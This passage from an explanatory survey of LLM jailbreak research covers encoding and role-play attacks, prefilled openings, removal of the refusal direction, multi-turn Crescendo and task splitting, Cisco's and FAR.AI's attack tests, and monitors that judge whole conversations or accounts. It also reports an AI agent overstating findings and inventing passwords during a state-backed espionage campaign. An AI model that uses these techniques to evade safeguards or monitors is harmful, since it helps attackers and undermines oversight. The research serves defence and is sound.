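Other sellers now present their products as a way to avoid having to find a new jailbreak prompt after each patch. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service advertised for $35 to $75 a month. Researchers at the security company Sophos think, with low confidence, that it runs on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. If so, Alibaba can't patch the seller's copy. Buyers may not need the seller, since *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found forum users teaching each other to run uncensored models themselves.

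Interest in jailbreaks has nevertheless kept growing. The Reddit forum devoted to them had 13,500 accounts when Shen and colleagues collected their data, and about 141,000 by the time of *Dark LLMs* (2025). The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic and that discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). Mentions of branded services such as WormGPT fell by 8.7%, while mentions of open-weight models rose sharply.

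Forum posts show what people talk about, and companies that sell protection have some reason to make the threat sound large. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), an academic study of cybercrime forums, found many requests for free access to "dark AI" services but surprisingly little discussion of anyone using them. One forum member dismissed such a product, saying anybody could do as well or better with a familiar ChatGPT jailbreak. The study still concludes that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

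## Why safety training leaves gaps: two explanations and their tests

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes that DAN and other jailbreaks might share: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They tested each by using it to design new attacks. Later researchers have looked more closely at the first words of a model's answer and at the numbers the model computes before and while it answers.

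### Competing objectives

Competing objectives arise when a prompt puts a model's safety training in conflict with its pre-training and its instruction training, which rewards doing what the user asks. The model can then refuse only by doing something the rest of its training discourages.

One such prompt includes an instruction to begin the answer with a few words of cheerful agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and instruction training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written those words, pre-training makes it more likely to continue with the answer, because in written text people who have just agreed to help rarely refuse in the next sentence.

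Another kind of prompt tells the model not to use the usual language of refusal. The cooking assistant normally apologizes and offers a different soup, so a customer might tell it to do neither. That makes the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and the model begins some other way. Wei and colleagues think DAN worked both by giving dense instructions for playing a character and by asking for answers that began with the character's name.

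### Mismatched generalization

Pre-training covers a huge variety of text, including many languages, file formats and codes. Safety training uses far fewer and much less varied examples. A model can therefore learn to follow requests written in a form it has never seen refused. If the restaurant's sample conversations are all in plain English, the assistant may decline to give the soup recipe in English but reveal it to someone who asks in Morse code.

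The main example in *Jailbroken* is a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 probably learned this encoding in pre-training and could follow encoded instructions directly, but its safety training probably contained few or no encoded requests. The same explanation covers requests that split a sensitive word into pieces, ask for an unusual output format or appear among many unrelated instructions.

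The two explanations overlap, and the story about the old cook fits both. Once a jailbreak has succeeded, it is easy to say that it found a gap in safety training. Better evidence comes from cases where an explanation predicts that a small change to the prompt, or a different model, will make the attack fail.

### The test on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues tried 30 ways of asking for forbidden things, including the plain request as a control. They designed most of them based on the two explanations. For comparison, they took four of the most popular jailbreaks from a website where users shared and rated them. People had developed these "ad hoc" jailbreaks by trial and error.

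The first set contained 32 prompts. Sixteen were the harmful examples in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, and the other 16 came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The developers had used such examples to guide their safety training, so the models should have handled them well. The second set contained 317 requests written by GPT-4, all of which both models refused when asked plainly. The researchers didn't look at this set until they had collected the answers, so they could not have adjusted their attacks to suit it.

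The researchers labelled the answers themselves. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the forbidden topic, even an incorrect one, so the success rates measure how often the models complied but not how useful the answers were.

| Way of asking | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | refused by selection | refused by selection |
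| Encoding alone | 34% | 38% | not tested | not tested |
| Best ad hoc jailbreak on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Largest combination of techniques | 94% | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

On GPT-4, the new attacks worked only moderately better than the best ad hoc jailbreak, a role-play prompt that itself combined several techniques. The difference was much larger on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained specifically to refuse harmful role play. Three of the four ad hoc jailbreaks never worked on it, and the fourth worked 9% of the time. Claude also refused a harmless question placed inside one of the role-play prompts. The training apparently blocked most role-play jailbreaks, with some false positives, but other kinds of attacks still worked.

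The researchers also changed single parts of their attacks. Asking GPT-4 to open with words of agreement worked on 7 of the 32 requests, compared with 2 when the opening was a simple greeting. That difference is small enough to be chance, and neither version worked on Claude. The evidence is stronger for banning the language of refusal, which worked on 8 requests with GPT-4 and 5 with Claude. Reversing the rules so that they encouraged apologies reduced both numbers to zero.

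Mismatched generalization can be tested on a weaker model. If encoded requests work because a model can read them but has not learned to refuse them, they should fail on a model that can't read them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than GPT-4, gave a harmful answer to only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were off topic or showed that it had not understood. The role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore better at resisting role-play, but it was vulnerable to encoded requests that the weaker model usually could not understand.

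Wei and colleagues had no access to either company's training data or the models' internals, so they describe their confirmation as indirect. They call the attack in the last row of the table adaptive, but nobody revised a prompt in response to a model's answers. In that row, a request counts as answered if any of the prepared attacks worked, which for the 32 requests meant any of 28.

Both models are long out of date, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist many of the same tricks, but combining tricks can still help. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and found that familiar techniques worked much better together than alone. They used only 70 prompts on one model, which is too few to show how common this is. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large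 Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for particular failures as still poorly understood.

### Shallow safety alignment

If a few words of agreement can lead a model to give a full harmful answer, safety training may have changed little beyond the first few words of its responses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. The researchers, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, won an Outstanding Paper Award for the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, according to *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025).

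The researchers first tested how much a refusal depends on its opening. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. They then gave the same requests to the base model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with a five-word apology. For Google's Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pre-training already makes a base model likely to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get good results by teaching the model little more than the opening.

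To find out whether developers' training had in fact done this, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and went through it token by token. At each position they compared the probabilities that the chat model and its base model gave to every possible next token, assuming that the answer so far had been harmful. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

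D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model, respectively, give to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero if the two models agree completely. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D was far higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. So once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. This comparison can't separate safety training from the rest of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, but it shows that all of that training together did little to stop a harmful answer after its opening.

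A simplified case shows why ordinary tests can miss the problem. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is 1, so the model passes every test that uses plain requests. But an attacker who gets past the first token will receive the rest of the answer.

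The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes itself. A model that has learned to open with an apology almost never begins a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

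The chat version of Llama 2 continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Some interfaces let users supply the start of an answer directly, as Anthropic's interface for programmers did in 2024. Other attacks use a program to search for a string of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing when the string is added to the request. Sampling many answers at different settings may also eventually produce one that doesn't open with an apology, which could partly explain the inconsistent refusals in *The Instability of Safety*.

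Shallow alignment mainly helps explain competing objectives, since it shows why it is so hard for a model to recover once it has begun by agreeing. It does less to explain why a model doesn't begin with an apology when a request is encoded.

### What deeper training changed

Qi and colleagues then trained the chat version of Llama 2 on examples that people would not normally write. In half of them, the model refused a harmful request at once. In the other half, the answer began with 1 to 100 tokens of harmful instructions, then switched abruptly to a refusal. The restaurant company could similarly write conversations in which the assistant names two ingredients of the soup and then declines to go on. The researchers built their examples from 256 harmful requests and mixed in ordinary ones to keep the model useful.

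| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed string, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computed string, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The extra training unsurprisingly worked best against supplied openings, because it had used examples of the same kind. The drops in the other rows are more impressive, since the model had not trained on those attacks, but computed strings still worked almost a fifth of the time. The model became only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the extra training.

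Further training can also remove shallow safety behaviour quickly. With 100 harmful examples, six small updates to the weights raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the biggest changes were again in the first few tokens. After a full round of such training, the model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, but only 4.6% of the time when the training method kept the first five tokens close to the original model. A company could impose this restriction on customers who retrain its model on its servers, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave it out.

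These were small models. Qi and colleagues also expect that attackers who adapt to the deeper training may find ways around it, and Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, told O'Regan that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient. Other teams have since extended the idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of safety training, tested on three models, suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard training did. Much of that gain came well past the opening tokens.

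### A common mechanism inside the model

A model can also continue a harmful answer while its activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it reads and writes, contain a signal that something is wrong. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), this signal became clearer as the harmful answer grew longer, but it was easy to detect only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Findings like this have led researchers to look for the causes of jailbreaks in activations. They hope to find one internal change behind many different prompts, which developers could then repair instead of blocking prompts one at a time.

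Much of this work builds on a result by Arditi and colleagues, which *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises. They averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. In 13 open-weight chat models, adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while its other abilities stayed largely intact. Refusal in those models therefore depended heavily on one fairly simple signal, which anyone with the weights can remove without a jailbreak prompt.

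In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) used the same method to compare jailbreaks. They ran 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak to get a "jailbreak vector". These vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, even when the prompts looked unrelated to a human reader.

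The researchers then took jailbreaks that had already succeeded and subtracted a vector from the model's activations while it answered. The success rate without this change was 100%, because only successful jailbreaks were included. Subtracting a vector derived from any one type of jailbreak lowered the average success rate across all types to below 14%, and usually below 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to between 57% and 71%, so disturbing the model explains some of the effect, but not most of it. The random vector also sometimes produced broken answers, whereas the jailbreak vectors mostly produced clear refusals.

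A vector made from a prompt that exploits competing objectives could also stop one that exploits mismatched generalization, so the two may have similar effects inside the model despite relying on different gaps in its training. But Ball and colleagues left out fully encoded requests, the clearest example of mismatched generalization, and all multi-turn attacks. They found that effective jailbreaks usually weakened the model's internal signal that a request was harmful, but a larger drop did not clearly make a jailbreak more effective.

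In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found less uniform results by measuring a model's signal for harmfulness separately from its signal for refusal. On Llama 3.1, DAN-style persona prompts left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed refusal, while disguising requests as computer code suppressed both. This fits the two explanations quite well. With a persona, the model registers the harm but its training to comply outweighs its safety training, and with code, it doesn't register the harm. More strangely, a program that automatically reworded requests weakened the harmfulness signal, and the model answered even though the refusal signal stayed active.

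In all three cases, the harmfulness signal partly returned once the model was writing its answer, though less strongly for requests disguised as code. By then the model was already committed to answering. This agrees with the finding that safety training has little effect on the later part of an answer.

### From blocking prompts to repairing the mechanism

Chua and colleagues tried to use this returning signal. They retrained two models so that harmful requests activated the harmfulness and refusal signals together, both while the model processed the request and during the first 32 tokens of its answer. An attacker who suppresses one signal should then also have to suppress the other. The success rate, averaged over four kinds of attack, fell to less than a quarter of its original level on both models, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before. Because this is an average,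 one kind of attack could still work well, and a determined attacker will look for it.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar observation, that jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal. Its method removes the signal during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. The developer then only has to imitate what jailbreaks do to the model, without needing an example of each one. Corrections also seem to carry over between sets of attacks in models that handle images. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), a correction estimated from one collection of attacks worked almost as well on others, and its success rates differed from those of the original correction by at most 1.7 percentage points.

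Similarity between models may also explain why several DAN prompts worked on systems from different companies. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak carried over more often when the two models represented text similarly. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests also made it vulnerable to jailbreaks that worked on the other. A developer who trains a model on a competitor's answers could therefore inherit weaknesses even if all those answers are harmless.

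These results make a general repair look more feasible than the history of DAN suggests, but they do not show that one exists. Most come from small open models and from attacks designed before the defence. Attackers can also target this kind of repair, as *Revisiting JBShield* shows by breaking an earlier activation-based defence before rebuilding it. Developers have other ways to cover whole classes of attack, such as classifiers outside the model and consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one.

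### Can jailbreaks be ruled out?

Wei and colleagues argue that jailbreaks may be inherent in the way companies train models. In the method used for InstructGPT, the training algorithm penalises the model for moving too far from its pre-trained behaviour, so safety always has to compete with that penalty. Making the model larger doesn't remove this conflict, and it adds abilities that safety training may not cover, as the encoded requests showed. The researchers recommend building human values into pre-training and using safeguards as capable as the model itself, since a filter can't flag an encoded request it can't decode. Their argument applies to a particular way of training and to weak safeguards, and they don't claim that every possible model would be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

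Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, make a stronger claim and offer a mathematical proof. They divide each prompt into a concept (what the user wants to know) and a query (how the user asks for it). In the restaurant example, the house soup recipe is the concept, and the story about the old cook is one of many possible queries. The attacker may change the query but not the concept.

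The first part of the proof concerns pre-training. A model that imitates its training text well will also imitate the harmful parts if they make up a large enough share of the text. The second part concerns the model after safety training. Su and colleagues consider all the ways the model could divide its probability among possible answers to a harmful concept. They count a division as harmful if the total probability of the harmful answers reaches some threshold. They argue that safety training can't keep the model's probability concentrated on the safe answers, so an attacker who changes the query has some chance of pushing that total over the threshold.

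The proof rests on three assumptions. The first is that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, whatever the query. The second is that the model gives a meaningful answer to nearly any sensible prompt, which excludes a model that gives the same refusal to every unusual query. The third is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. Experiments support the third assumption for today's models, since sampling at different settings can bring harmful answers back. It would not hold for a model that had never learned the dangerous information and could not work it out. The restaurant could therefore protect its recipe completely by keeping it out of the training files and the system prompt.

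Even if every assumption holds, the proof doesn't show how much work an attacker would need to do. A model that produces a harmful answer on only 0.01% of independent tries can still be jailbroken, but an attacker needs about 6,900 tries for an even chance, compared with about ten at a success rate of 7%. The theory also allows for changes to training to make a difference. Su and colleagues propose a modified form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and report that models trained with it resisted attacks better than conventionally trained models on two standard sets of tests, with no loss of general performance. Their proof also covers only the model, so it leaves open how often a classifier would block a harmful answer and whether the company would close the attacker's account long before the 6,900th try.

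## Harmful requests spread over many turns: Cisco's test of fifteen models

DAN and most of the attacks in *Jailbroken* fit into a single message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can start without asking for anything plainly harmful and use each answer to decide what to write next. In May 2026 the networking company Cisco published a test of how well fifteen commercial models resisted single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against most of the models, sometimes several times as often.

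### Why a conversation is harder to police

Suppose a customer asks the restaurant's cooking assistant what gives the house soup its body, then which vegetables go into it in autumn, how long the stock simmers, and whether the herbs go in before the cream. Any of these questions could come from a curious diner or someone with an allergy, and the company would probably want the assistant to answer. After a dozen of them, she has most of the recipe without ever having asked for it, and a filter that checks one message at a time would have had no reason to block any of her questions.

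A language model receives the whole conversation each time it writes, so its earlier answers also affect what it writes next. By the time the customer asks about quantities, the assistant has been discussing the soup freely. A sudden refusal fits badly after that, much as it does after an opening that agrees to help. Crescendo, a well-known attack of this kind, starts with a harmless question and escalates in small steps that build on the model's replies.

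*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) looked for this effect in a model's activations. The researchers trained a small classifier on those activations to label each token of the final answer as harmful or benign, and compared several ways of presenting the same attack. The model's own earlier answers could push its activations in a benign direction, which may make a refusal less likely. But the attack generally still worked when the researchers put the conversation's context into one long prompt, so for Crescendo the harmless-looking context may matter more than the number of turns.

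A refused user can also try again. She can give a reason for asking, or change the subject and return to the request later, and she may learn from the refusal which part to reword. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes a multi-turn attack as a series of linked decisions about what to send, how to use the model's replies, and when to retry, change direction or stop. A static attack can't adjust to the model's replies. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites a test in which people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that stopped over 90% of single-turn attacks.

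### Fifteen models, two kinds of attack

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models, whose weights the developers have not published. Four came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, three from Amazon and one from Google. The other two were xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, counted once with reasoning on and once with it off.

Cisco gave every model the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Most standard safety tests leave out multi-turn attacks. HarmBench, a widely used set of 510 harmful behaviours, has only single-turn tests.

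The multi-turn attacks belonged to five families, described in Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026). Crescendo attacks escalate gradually. In a "refusal reframe", the attacker responds to a refusal by presenting herself or her purpose differently, for example as a cook with a legitimate need for the recipe. Role-play attacks use a persona, as DAN did, and misdirection hides what the attacker wants behind vague or misleading wording. In the last family, the attacker breaks the request into parts and combines the answers.

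| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |
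| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-prompt score, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Against the five Claude models, single-prompt attacks succeeded only 2.2% to 3.6% of the time, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% to 16.2% of the time. For eight of the fifteen models, the single-prompt and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

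No single strategy accounts for the result. Across all models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role play. *APort Vault* (2026) found a much less even pattern when it tested AI agents that make payments and counted the transfers they should not have made. Extra turns raised the number of successes from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183 for a technique that relied on forged receipts, but made hardly any difference for the other techniques. Those agents worked in one narrow setting, but the test shows that an average multi-turn success rate can hide a lot of variation between techniques.

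The two columns in Cisco's table also come from different sets of attacks. Cisco's researchers chose many of the prompts because they were likely to work, so neither column estimates how often ordinary attackers succeed. The researchers counted attacks rather than conversations. An average conversation contained 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher than the table suggests. Cisco judged success using its own labelling process, and Conley and Chang did not recheck those judgements.

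Cisco tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would usually have. In *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Cisco sells such guardrails, so it gains if buyers distrust the safeguards built into models. In its own summary of the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and mentions its product, Cisco AI Defense, a few lines later. But it also published the Amazon results, which don't fit the simple claim that conversations are more dangerous than single prompts.

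The summary also suggests that developers who publicly emphasise safety tend to have narrower gaps between the two rates. The test covered only five developers, so this pattern is hard to distinguish from coincidence.

### Amazon's Nova models and Grok's reasoning setting

For each of the three Nova models, the attack success rate was at least 26 percentage points lower in conversations than with single prompts. The number of attacks cannot explain a difference this large. Conley and Chang do not suggest a cause, and describe their study as comparative rather than causal.

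One possible explanation is that the two sets of attacks test different weaknesses. Across all fifteen models, single-prompt failures were concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, led by one that Cisco labels "Imposter AI", which worked 37.5% of the time. If Amazon's safety training covered such prompts badly but gradual escalation better, the Nova models would show this pattern. Cisco did not compare single-prompt and multi-turn versions of each request, so the same request might still work better on the Nova models when spread over several turns.

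Small models may also be worse at following a long build-up, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to understand encoded requests. Multi-turn attacks succeeded about half as often on GPT-5.4's smaller versions, Mini and Nano, as on GPT-5.4 itself. In Cisco's earlier test of eight open-weight models, covered in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, a very small Google model had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate, 25.9%. But size is at most part of the explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the newer test, did no better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

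Despite the reversal, multi-turn attacks worked more often on Nova Lite and Nova Micro than on GPT-5.4. Of the Nova models, only Nova 2 Lite did well, with the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all fifteen models.

The Grok result is easier to interpret because Cisco changed only one setting. With reasoning on, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, and that of single prompts from 34.2% to 24.0%. The written reasoning may help the model detect where a conversation is heading before it starts to answer. That would explain why the setting helped more in conversations, but Cisco did not test this explanation, and a result from one model can't show that reasoning always helps. According to Help Net Security, reasoning is off by default, so customers who never change the setting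 get the more vulnerable version.

### What twenty tries can do

Some of the increase in conversations may come simply from having more chances. Suppose each try succeeds 3% of the time, which is close to the Claude models' rate for single prompts. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46, or about 46%.

Five independent tries would give 14%, roughly the Claude models' multi-turn rate. For GPT-5.4, about ten tries would raise the rate from 2.7% to 24.7%. An attacker could thus get increases of this size without using the conversation's context. *MT-JailBench* warns of the same problem in comparisons between attack methods, since one method may beat another just because it allows more attempts.

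Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because some requests are much harder than others. In Cisco's multi-turn test, the success rate ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, though each figure is based on fewer than 80 attacks. Suppose an attack works 6% of the time on half of all requests and never on the other half. The average is still 3% per attempt, but at least one of twenty attempts succeeds for only about 35% of requests. In the extreme case, the attack always works on 3% of requests and never on the rest, so repeating it doesn't help.

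If an attacker learns from each refusal, her tenth try may be much better than her first. A refusal that stays in the conversation may make the model more likely to refuse again, but she can start a new conversation, as some of the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed did. She may also lose her account before her twentieth try. The true figure can therefore be well above or below 46%.

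### Task splitting and the November 2025 espionage campaign

In task splitting, the attacker divides harmful work into parts that each look innocent. Unlike in a Crescendo attack, the model never has to give a harmful answer, because the harm comes only from combining the answers, which the attacker can do elsewhere. For example, someone who asks the cooking assistant about stock on Monday and herbs on Thursday can combine the answers into a recipe at home.

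The usual kind of refusal does little to stop this, since a model that refused every innocent-looking part would be useless to everyone else who asks for the same thing. CybersecAsia describes a study led by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. A coding assistant refused the vast majority of malicious requests when the researchers made them directly. When they broke the same requests into the steps of an ordinary programming job, it complied with all of them.

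Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, a version of its model that can write and run software. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had used Claude to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

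The group combined task splitting with role play. Its software divided the work into small technical jobs and gave them to Claude without the wider context, so each job looked legitimate. The operators also claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. Security firms do give Claude work of this kind, so a model that sees only one job has little reason to refuse it. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people making a few important decisions.

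Claude's errors hindered the group. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign. At its peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human operator could have done. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. A slower and smaller operation might have taken longer to notice.

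Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect such campaigns earlier. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which could see only what happened on its own service. In its first announcement, the company overstated the speed as thousands of requests per second, which it corrected the next day.

### Judging the whole conversation

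A safeguard classifier can read the whole conversation instead of each message separately, but it needs a better way to reach a decision than averaging the messages' risk scores. If each of the customer's twelve questions about soup scores 1 out of 10 for risk, the average is 1, no matter how much of the recipe she has collected. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis that reaches the same conclusion about averaging in general. It also describes other designs that assess the conversation so far at every turn, including one meant to block the first answer that would make the harm possible.

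*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of an answer in the context of the conversation as the model writes it, so it can catch text that would look harmless on its own. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the system in 226,000 red-teaming queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries for an earlier version that judged requests and answers separately. At the earlier version's rate, they would have found about four, so the improvement could be partly luck. The researchers set the classifier to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations, which suggests that developers can tolerate very few false positives.

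Monitors also have to act at the right moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some with harmful tasks split into parts and others with harmless tasks for comparison. They counted a warning as well timed only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the attacker's goal. An earlier warning would interrupt ordinary users, and a later one would come too late to prevent the harm. In the split tasks, the window for a well-timed warning was typically ten messages long.

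On split tasks, the monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. But all 17 versions that Pramod and colleagues tested were poor at recognising when the harm began. Many warnings came too early or too late, so a developer who relied on the 0.95 would overestimate the monitor's usefulness. The researchers also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. That could mean 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because many of the harmless transcripts resembled attacks. A language model also played both the agent and its tools, so real conversations may be messier.

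### Judging the account, and what it costs

Someone who splits a task over several days can evade a monitor that covers only one conversation. The developer can respond by monitoring accounts, which is how Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such monitoring depends on knowing which requests come from the same person, and that mistakes in linking them lead to missed attacks or blocked harmless users. It also shows that stronger identity checks take away some of users' privacy and access.

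Account monitoring also requires a developer to keep information about past conversations, which some customers don't want. Hospitals, for example, may have to protect what they send to a model, and many businesses had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for these models for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this overrode the earlier agreements. Anthropic promised not to train on the stored conversations and to log any access by its staff.

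JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these models need safeguards that work over "a retained window of usage data" because some misuse, such as task splitting, shows up only across many requests. Anthropic keeps records for every customer, though the great majority have done nothing wrong, because it can't look for a pattern in records it has deleted. People with ordinary consumer accounts saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

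Businesses objected that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. In early September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from it. Anthropic said a new system would eventually give these customers the privacy of zero retention while still letting it watch for misuse. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August, intended to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers. It is not yet known whether either system can detect a task that someone has spread over weeks as well as a search of stored conversations could.

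## Sixty-seven techniques combined: FAR.AI's test of four models

Shida and colleagues had tried combining familiar tricks on only one small model. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a far larger test. Timm and colleagues combined 67 jailbreak techniques in 1,500 ways and tried the combinations on four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (still often called xAI). They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini but none for Claude and GPT.

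### Four roles

The researchers sort the 67 techniques by what each one does in a prompt. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own. In the restaurant example, the story about the old cook is a core strategy because it contains the request for the soup recipe.

The 21 augmentations make the model more likely to grant a separate request, for example by giving it a persona or claiming some kind of authority, as when a customer says she is a food inspector. The 17 transforms change the form of the text, for example by putting it in Morse code or sending it as a picture. The six follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply, usually to ask for more detail.

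The roles correspond loosely to the two explanations in *Jailbroken*. Many augmentations create competing objectives, while transforms rely on mismatched generalization. A transform can also hide a request from a filter outside the model.

The researchers built each attack from one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform, and sometimes a follow-up. They allowed only one transform because models often can't read text that has gone through two. They call an attack a variant once all its wording and settings are fixed.

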